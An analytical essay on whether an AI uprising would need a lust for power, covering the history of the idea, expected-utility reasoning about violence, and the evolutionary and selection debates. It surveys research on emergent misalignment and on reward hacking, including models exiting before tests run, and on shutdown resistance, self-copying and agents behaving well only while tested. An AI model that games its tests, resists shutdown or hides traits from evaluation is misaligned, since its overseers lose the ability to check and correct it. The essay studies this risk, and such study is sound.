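# Would a robot uprising need a lust for power, and would violence serve the machines?

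## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

A robot uprising is a revolt in which machines seize control by force from the people who built them. The modern idea began on the stage about a century ago, and engineers and philosophers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now seriously debate it. They usually use the broader term "AI takeover", which means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, with or without force.

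People who doubt that there will be a robot uprising often combine two claims in one argument. They say machines have no lust for power, so a machine would get on with its job and leave people alone.

One claim, about motive, is that takeover requires an appetite for power, meaning a wish to control others for its own sake, and that machines will lack it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued along these lines.

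The other claim is about means, and it does not depend on the claim about motive. Even if a machine had some reason to care what people do, murder and revolt would be a risky and resource-intensive way to finish a programmed task, so the machine would do better to ignore people and keep working.

### A short history

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced both the word "robot" and the familiar plot of a robot uprising in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and first staged in Prague early in 1921. His Robots are manufactured workers whose designer left out every human trait that does not help with work. In the first act, the man in charge of training them assures a visitor, Helena Glory, that they have "no will of their own. No soul. No passion," but in the third act a Robot stabs him in the back.

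Čapek's characters disagree about why the Robots revolted. Dr. Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred Robots more like people at the request of Helena, who hoped they would then hate people less. One of the altered Robots, Radius, tells her, "I want to be master over people." So even in this founding story, the appetite for power comes from human meddling. But the business manager, Busman, doubts that it explains much. He works out that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones, and he blames the sheer number of Robots instead.

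The plot also bears on the claim about means, because the revolt ruins the Robots. Their manifesto orders them to kill all of mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and then go back to work. They do so, sparing one builder because he works with his hands. But Helena has burnt the formula for making Robots, and the engineers who might have worked it out again are dead. The Robots reckon that they will all be gone within twenty years. When the builder asks why they did it, Čapek has Radius reply that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." A play is no evidence about real machines, and Čapek complained that critics made too much of his. He wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

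Forty years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines could do harm without hatred, by carrying out a badly chosen purpose too literally and too fast for anyone to step in. If a bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game with the wrong scoring rules may choose a strategy that wins on points but loses the country. Wiener wrote that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

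The owner of the bottle factory loses his money because he finds out too late, not because anything in the factory resists him. Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and the two do not fully go together. Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. He thought machines came closer to dominating people as they improved, but he did not explain what would motivate them to do so.

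Four months later, in the same journal, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel took the opposite view. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these." Samuel may not have noticed how much he conceded with that last phrase, because much of the later case for worry concerns what the subsidiary intentions might include. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He endorsed an older remark of Wiener's that machines have no "independent will" and threaten people through human stupidity and shortcomings. Samuel and the earlier Wiener therefore agreed that machines have no will, and the remaining dispute was over how much damage they could do without one.

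By the late 1990s several technologists, including Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis, were predicting that machines would dominate humanity. In *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver (2000) replied that a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable. Warwick had treated superior intelligence as enough to gain power, but they pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. They objected more sharply that almost every writer on the subject simply assumes that machines able to dominate people would want to, an assumption they said may be only an unconscious projection of human motives.

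Whitby and Oliver also asked why robots would bother to seek power over people, since it would take a great deal of effort. They drew on the social scientist Perri 6, who had argued that robots would need vast knowledge of the world, judgement and an ability to act together. He thought robots could get these only by becoming "machine persons", full members of human society. Whitby and Oliver accepted that the knowledge would take great effort to acquire but denied that this made takeover impossible.

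Their challenge was fair in that an explanation was missing, but it didn't show that none could exist. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 offered the explanation that control might be useful to a machine whatever its goal.

### The terms

Wiener's factory can illustrate all the definitions if we put a highly capable AI system, which we will call the controller, in charge of it.

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. For the controller, it is the number of bottles made. An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. The controller buys sand because glass is made from sand, and it would stop if it found a cheaper substitute. Power can be either kind of goal. A tyrant who enjoys ruling wants control over others for its own sake, while a general who seizes a bridge to get his army home wants control of it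 only until the last soldier is across.

*Orthogonality* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, a controller could outthink every living economist and still pursue only bottles. It would not necessarily see that this is a poor goal, but intelligence alone would not make it want to rule either.

A system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. In this example, the owner wanted profit, but the controller pursues output. *Takeover* would mean that the controller and its copies came to run the power grid, the banks and the police so completely that no government could close a bottle factory. *Violence* means deliberately killing or injuring people, or threatening to. Having a guard shot to keep the furnaces lit would count as violence, but letting fumes drift over the town would not, even if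 many people fell ill.

The last term needs some arithmetic. *Expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome of an act, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and summed:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

An optimising system picks the act with the highest expected total. Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner has an even chance of closing the plant after 1 million more bottles, and that otherwise it will make 3 million. If the controller carries on as before, its expected output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 million bottles. If it first makes a good case to the owner for staying open, the chance of the longer run rises to 80%, and the expected output to 2.6 million. It could also attack the owner and his staff. It could then make 10 million bottles if the attack succeeded, but would be scrapped and make none if it failed.

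### Why the claims are independent

Whether the attack is worth making depends on its chance of success. The table gives the expected utility of each act, in millions of bottles, for three versions of the controller. The version in the last row has an appetite for power, meaning that it values control over people for its own sake, as highly as 5 million bottles.

| What the controller values | Chance that an attack succeeds | Carry on | Persuade | Attack |
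|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles only | 10% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Bottles only | 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Bottles, and control for its own sake | 10% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

At a 30% chance of success, a controller with no interest in power chooses violence, because violence yields the most bottles. At 10%, even a controller that wants power leaves people unharmed, because the pleasure of ruling does not make up for the likelihood of being scrapped. Proving that a machine does or does not lust for power is therefore not enough to show whether it would fight, since that also depends on whether violence would serve its goals.

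Some sceptics hold one claim without the other. Crawford (2023), in an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, considers the reply that AI has no will of its own too weak, since bridges have no will either and sometimes collapse. He objects instead that a machine that built fortresses to keep one button pressed would get a very poor return on its resources, and he sees no economic incentive for anyone to build such a machine.

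The table also shows a gap in the claim about means. Ignoring people is never the best choice in it, because persuasion is best whenever attacking isn't. To get from "murder would be a poor method" to "the machine would ignore people", a sceptic needs the further premise that no gentler way of influencing people is worth the effort. Sometimes that will be true. If making the case to the owner meant producing a million fewer bottles, the controller would do better to carry on quietly than to try persuasion. But the sceptic has to argue this case by case, and the answer can change as a machine grows more capable, since it depends partly on the chance that an attack succeeds.

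A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue it, then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. It does not necessarily draw up such a table before it acts. Expected utility is a standard for judging which act would best serve a goal, and we need evidence to tell how closely any actual machine follows it.

### What "uprising" runs together

The word "uprising" suggests armed revolt like the one Čapek staged, with a manifesto, captured weapons and deliberate killing. People also use the word for three kinds of behaviour that need no weapons.

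Resisting shutdown is the most modest of them. The controller disables its off switch or copies itself to a computer that the owner doesn't know about. Nobody gets hurt, and the controller doesn't need any plans to govern anyone. It needs only an unfinished task and some grasp that a machine without electricity can't make bottles, so the claim about appetite hardly applies to this case.

Harm as a side effect requires even less. A controller that drains the town's reservoir to cool its furnaces may have no representation of the townspeople. A machine that simply gets on with its work, as the sceptic pictures it, can therefore ruin people it ignores completely.

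Gaining control without force is harder to recognise. The controller might buy up the debts of the firms around it, become the only supplier a government can rely on, or give advice so good that ministers stop checking it. Wiener's Greek slave held that kind of power over his master. If people knowingly hand over authority and can take it back, as they might with Perri 6's machine persons, this is not a takeover, because the control is neither lasting nor against their will. If they cannot take it back, the result may be as permanent as conquest. The argument that violence is wasteful does not rule out this outcome, since a machine that found violence wasteful would have good reason to seek control without force.

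## Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Whitby and Oliver complained in 2000 that writers on robot takeover simply assumed machines would want power. Pinker, LeCun and Zador give a reason to think machines won't. They argue that people's desire to rule one another comes from a particular history that machines don't share.

### The argument from evolution

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes history's megalomaniac despots to testosterone-sensitive brain circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. In his view, forecasters of a machine revolt have projected an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself. He finds it telling that many of them never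 consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilisation.

Four years later he explained where the confusion comes from. In human brains, writes Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", because a competitive process produced the whole package. LeCun and Zador made much the same case that year in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The shared argument has four steps:

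1. The drive to dominate is an adaptation. It spread among our ancestors because it helped them survive and reproduce.
2. Adaptations come from natural selection.
3. Engineers design AI systems, which never had to survive and reproduce.
4. AI systems will therefore lack the drive, unless somebody builds it in.

LeCun and Zador add examples from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though rival males sometimes fight. A female elephant is presumably about as clever as a male, so extra intelligence can't explain why the males fight. Pinker's remark about women relies on the same comparison within a species. Together, these examples are a good answer to the claim that a clever system must want to rule.

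Pinker's example of women suggests that intelligence doesn't require a wish to dominate, but it is weaker evidence of how a system without that wish would behave. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who shares Pinker's view, repeats the example in an essay for Human Progress but qualifies it in a footnote. Women may be less inclined to conquest, he writes, but they still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. So someone with no interest in ruling can still fight when threatened.

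The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third, because a trait that natural selection gave animals may have other sources. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to the ability to fly, which birds evolved and engineers then gave to aeroplanes. Their conclusion requires the stronger premise that no other process, including training on human writing, could produce a drive to dominate.

### Testosterone, aggression and leadership

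LeCun and Zador also make the testable claims that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence, and that people who seek positions of power "are rarely the smartest among us."

Geniole and colleagues pooled the human research on testosterone in *Is Testosterone Linked to Human Aggression?* (2020) and found very weak correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between men's usual testosterone level and their aggression was 0.07, and among women it was practically zero. Short-term changes in testosterone correlated somewhat more strongly with aggression, at 0.16 in men. When experimenters gave people testosterone, the effect was about 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 means that of two men picked at random, the one with more testosterone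 will be the more aggressive about 52% of the time.

Large doses of testosterone may have a greater effect on aggression. In *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, Chegeni and colleagues combined randomised trials of testosterone and related drugs and found that the drugs did increase it. Results vary between individual trials, though. In Björkqvist's Finnish trial of 1994, the men who took a placebo reported more irritability and anger than the men who took testosterone. A review, *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly*, compares two other trials. Pope and colleagues gave healthy men 600 milligrams a week for six weeks and made them more aggressive. O'Connor and colleagues gave 200 milligrams a week to men with a testosterone deficiency. Those men became no more aggressive, and their anger fell.

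*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27, after correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. By the same calculation as before, the more intelligent of two people will be the stronger leader about 59% of the time. Because the correlation is modest, the most intelligent person in a large organisation will seldom be in charge. The remark about who seeks power can therefore be literally true, even though intelligence and leadership tend to go together.

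The claim that testosterone matters more than intelligence has less support. The correlation between intelligence and leadership is roughly four times the correlation between men's testosterone and aggression. The comparison is loose, because none of these studies measured a wish to dominate. People can be aggressive without seeking rank, and some become leaders reluctantly. Still, the figures don't support the claim.

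Pinker's main argument still holds, because evolved brain circuits could produce a drive to dominate even if differences in testosterone between adults explain little of it. LeCun and Zador accept that intelligence was "key to social dominance" among our ancestors, and the modern research on leadership also suggests that it helps people to lead. Intelligence may help someone gain power without increasing their wish for it.

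### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

The premise that AI systems stand outside natural selection is itself in dispute. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, accepts what sceptics say about evolution and draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects AI systems to evolve too. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

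- *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
- *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

None of the three conditions for natural selection requires genes or bodies. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three because companies sell many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

He imagines companies giving their AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and rivals copy it. After the agent goes months without a mistake, managers stop checking its work and give it control of bank accounts and hiring. Agents that make themselves hard to remove, for instance by becoming part of a power grid or a financial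 system, last longer.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and he says that no selfish intent is necessary. His examples include the liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it, and lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, even applies the term to a system that helps people build more capable but less understandable successors. So even if Hendrycks is right about selection, it could produce systems that spread at people's expense without having any appetite for power.

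He also appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a population. If copies exactly resemble their originals, it reduces to:

change in a trait's average = Cov(copies made, trait) / average number of copies made

The covariance, written Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the AI agents on a market always obey the law and half break it when they expect to get away with it. Each law-abiding agent leads to one copy in the next round, and each lawbreaker leads to 1.2, because it earns its owner more. The lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 55% after one round and 86% after ten. But if customers and regulators punish lawbreaking enough to reduce 1.2 copies to 0.8, the lawbreakers' share falls to about 10% after ten rounds. The equation describes both cases, so we can't use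 it alone to determine which one we are in.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, build their reply on this point. They observe that Lewontin's conditions also hold on a farm, with quite different results. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, largely by killing the aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is *blind*, meaning that nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from the broad definition, which AI meets, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. So far developers have decided which systems to build, release and retire, and GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild.

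They call such systems domesticated, but add that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In that case the danger would come from what the army wanted.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between firms doesn't have to erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has far more uses and even its designers understand little of what goes on inside it. But they reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, though some of the resulting potatoes were poisonous.

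Whose picture fits depends largely on how well developers can see what they are selecting. If they catch and withdraw a fraction *d* of the corner-cutting agents in each round of the example above, each such agent leads to an average of 1.2 × (1 − *d*) copies, which is less than one when *d* exceeds 1/6. Developers can therefore miss quite a few bad systems, as long as they catch enough to cancel out the commercial advantage. But agents that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over could push *d* close to zero.

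Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, which makes the argument circular. This is a fair objection to the idea that natural selection would create the trait, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because a trace of selfishness might come from elsewhere, such as a flaw in training, and selection could then multiply it. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers would have to miss the growing trait for many generations, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

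The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that view is too confident. Their 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They doubt that breeding AI resembles breeding cattle. Farmers chose animals for their milk or the colour of their fur, which had no bearing on who was in control. Developers choose AI systems for cognitive capacity, and humans were able to control animals because we had more of it.

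In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for playing strength have not made them any harder to control. Chess programs aren't a very good test, because a program that models only the board can't resist its owner, however well it plays. Boudry and Friederich had themselves noted that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they expect developers to build systems that have one.

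Müller and colleagues also object that people can copy and alter openly published AI systems cheaply, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Ordinary farmers and dog owners domesticated most species without a central plan, and a criminal who selects software for attacks is pursuing his own purposes. Boudry's distinction helps to explain where a harmful trait came from, but it doesn't reduce the harm to people who are attacked.

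The two sides continued the argument in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stressed that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also had only behaviour to judge by. That is true, but a dog that turns savage after seeming tame can bite only people nearby, whereas an AI system with a hidden fault may be running in thousands of places at once.

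Boudry and Friederich nearly agree with Müller and colleagues about AI systems that have "gone feral", like an animal that escapes its breeders and chooses its own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could do this by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They accept that many generations of such blind selection could produce machines that strive for dominance and fight being switched off. Boudry would ban the release of such systems, although he thinks some will probably get loose eventually through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues are more worried, partly because imperfect attempts to wipe out such systems would favour those best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They cite experiments in which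 AI systems have already copied themselves, but concede that evolution did not produce this ability.

Hendrycks is right, then, wherever systems that look after themselves are copied more, whether because their owners profit and nobody checks or because the systems copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich are right as long as people decide which systems to copy and can recognise the traits they want to remove. It may be hard to tell when one situation has replaced the other. Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that nobody has yet defined a measurable boundary between the two.

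### Killing without wanting to rule

Suppose the sceptics win this argument and machines never acquire a taste for domination. Pinker's own work on human violence suggests that this would remove only some of the reasons for killing. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he sorts the motives for violence into five:

- *Practical*: violence is a means to something else that the attacker wants.
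- *Dominance*: people fight for power, rank or glory, as individuals or as groups.
- *Revenge*: they punish a wrong, real or imagined.
- *Sadism*: they enjoy another person's suffering.
- *Ideology*: they kill for a vision of a perfect world.

Only dominance matches what we have called an appetite for power. A robber who shoots the only witness to his crime does it to stay out of prison, not to rule the witness.

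Pinker, drawing on the sociologist Donald Black, attributes perhaps a tenth of homicides to practical motives. Most of the rest come from quarrels, insults and grievances, which a machine without evolved passions might well be free of. But practical violence can reach a much larger scale, as when governments strike first at an enemy they fear or settlers drive people off land they want. It also depends least on any special emotion, since it takes only a goal, an obstacle and enough intelligence to connect the two. An appetite for power is therefore not necessary for violence, though this doesn't mean that a machine would kill.

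The sceptics' evolutionary argument also applies to compassion and guilt. These evolved too, and they often stop people from using violence to get what they want. If a machine has no drive to dominate because natural selection never shaped it, then it would start out without sympathy for the same reason.

In 2015 Pinker thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would fail to build safeguards into intelligent machines, since they already build them into table saws and food processors. In the 2019 chapter he considers a machine that is told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and floods a town to do it. He calls such stories self-refuting, because a machine clever enough to be so dangerous would be clever enough to balance conflicting goals and understand what its owners meant.

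His own maxim that being smart is not the same as wanting something weakens his argument here, because it implies that a machine can understand what its owners want without wanting it too. The machine could know that they would hate to see the town under water and still care only about the water level. Engineers may manage to make it care about the town through design and training, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

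The argument from evolution therefore shows that intelligence does not create an appetite for power, but a takeover may not need one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. Such a robot might resist being switched off even if it had no ambition. Boudry replies that developers could give it only goals that lapse when people tell it to stop.

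## Whether language models learn an appetite for power from human text

Even if machines never evolve a drive to dominate, they might learn one from people. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who wanted power. A model that can imitate those people might come to act like them.

### How a text predictor gets a character

A language model first learns to continue text during *pre-training*, and developers then turn it into an assistant during *post-training*.

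*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, explains how language models learn to represent human motives during pre-training. One of its examples is a story, partly written by a model, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and how far he would go to get it. It needs the same ability to continue a dictator's speech or a film script in which a computer turns against its crew.

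In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training then selects and refines one of the many characters the model can produce, which they call the Assistant. The selection is imperfect, partly because the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction are villains. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

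Paperclips have also turned up in the output of a finished assistant. When someone began the private reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". But the prompt had already implied that the model had a secret goal, so the completion is evidence of the stories it has learned, not of its actual goals.

If this account is right, machines could learn from human text the "alpha-male psychology" that Pinker thought they would lack. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania and resentment. But human writing is also full of compassion and guilt, so a model could learn those restraints along with the ambition.

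### Bad code and talk of ruling the world

In a well-known set of experiments, training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour led to a much broader range of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the reply was code with a security flaw, without any warning or comment.

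The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AIs, one model answered, "Humans should be enslaved by AI. AIs should rule the world." Another model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

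*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* measures misalignment with eight open-ended questions. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the paper's supplement counts a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. By that standard, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in some weaker models.

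Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models that learned from secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly malicious.
- Models that saw the same insecure code stayed mostly well behaved if the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

The last comparison suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

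new odds of malice = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability that an assistant is malicious starts at 1%, and that a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into its code half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. One flawed reply raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

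Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong. Under the formula, training on 6,000 flawed programs would rule out a helpful assistant, yet 80% of GPT-4o's answers after that training were not misaligned. Part of the reason may be that a merely careless programmer also writes insecure code.

The 20% figure counts any sufficiently harmful answer, not just those expressing a desire for power. One of the eight questions also asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, which invites answers about ruling. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". For example, the model told a bored user to try the expired medicines in the bathroom cabinet, which a system set on power would have little reason to do.

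Later work makes the effect look less clear-cut. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 1.75% to 5.25% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8% after training on the "educational" version that should have been harmless. The error ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that the educational version is worse, but it doesn't reproduce the original contrast either. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, describes a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences that gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.88%).

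Fine-tuning that damages earlier safety training could produce a rate of about 5% even if the model hasn't taken on a villainous character. This explains the 20% and 50% rates in OpenAI's larger models less well, especially since the models trained on secure code went through much the same process.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Developers would not normally train an assistant to plant security flaws, but they do reward models for passing automatic tests. A model may learn to pass these tests by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a program can exit with a success signal before the tests have run. Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that models which learned such tricks in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

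Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with openly available models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They rewarded a model for passing programming tests that it could cheat on. In one version, they described the cheats to the model and asked it not to use them. In another, they first trained it on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described the cheats.

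The researchers easily got models to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models that learned to cheat from the invented documents alone, the average misalignment rate across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One small model, Olmo 7B, scored 65% on a test of framing a colleague but only 2.5% on Betley and colleagues' questions. In a run that combined both versions, the largest model became less misaligned. Model size alone doesn't explain this inconsistency, though the researchers think even larger models might show more of the effect.

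According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid's team also found that the misalignment disappeared if they weakened the association between cheating and bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. But the remedy may depend on how developers deliver the message. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

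### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

If models take their characters from text, a century of fiction about robot revolts, along with warnings about AI takeover, might help produce the behavior the writers feared. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

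They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The bad choices would generally help with many aims, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Training text | Dilemmas that the added documents covered | Other dilemmas |
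|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, to 51%, on the dilemmas they covered, and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 51% suggests no leaning rather than a taste for power. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to dilemmas the documents had not covered.

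Some of this effect persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with extra bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training, although bad examples added only near the end of pre-training could have a lasting effect.

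Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that bad examples make the finished assistant worse, but that was true for only some of the training schedules. The experiment better supports their proposal that developers add more good AI characters to the training data, though the extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and each version was trained only once. They also only chose between two written options, which is very different from running a company's computers.

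### What models say they want

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic questioned language models directly and reported that larger ones more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Training on human feedback, then the main post-training method, made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down. Those models are long obsolete, and the result mainly shows that such statements change with size and training.

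The wishes a model states also change with instructions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt that tells a model to answer as someone who seeks to maximise power, and another that tells it to answer as someone who values humility and limited authority. Because a one-sentence instruction can request either answer, stated wishes are weak evidence of what a model wants.

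*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models by having them choose tasks and then carry them out. The models showed stable preferences, such as avoiding tedious work and choosing to explain concepts over giving relationship advice. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and training objectives did not explain many of them. The main findings do not include a wish for power, but choices between tasks like these would be unlikely to reveal one.

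### A lasting motive or a part

Training may give a model a motive that it carries from one situation to the next. Or the model may play whatever part the context suggests, and talk of enslaving humanity may be a line from a familiar script. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by testing whether the behaviour is consistent across contexts and persists over long tasks, and by taking measurements inside the model.

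The results so far mostly count against a lasting motive, which should show up consistently. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code, like the training examples. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger word appeared. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful material. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

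But inconsistency isn't always reassuring. MacDiarmid's team found that ordinary safety training made their cheating model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A developer who tested only conversations could wrongly conclude that the bad character was gone.

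A motive should also affect effort, because people usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. From some of these choices they worked out a ranking of the outcomes, which predicted about 94% of the remaining choices. Then they asked each model to write essays and other pieces for a competition whose sponsor would fund a named outcome if the entry won.

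Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking doesn't show that a model is motivated by it. None of the outcomes gave the model any power, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models want it.

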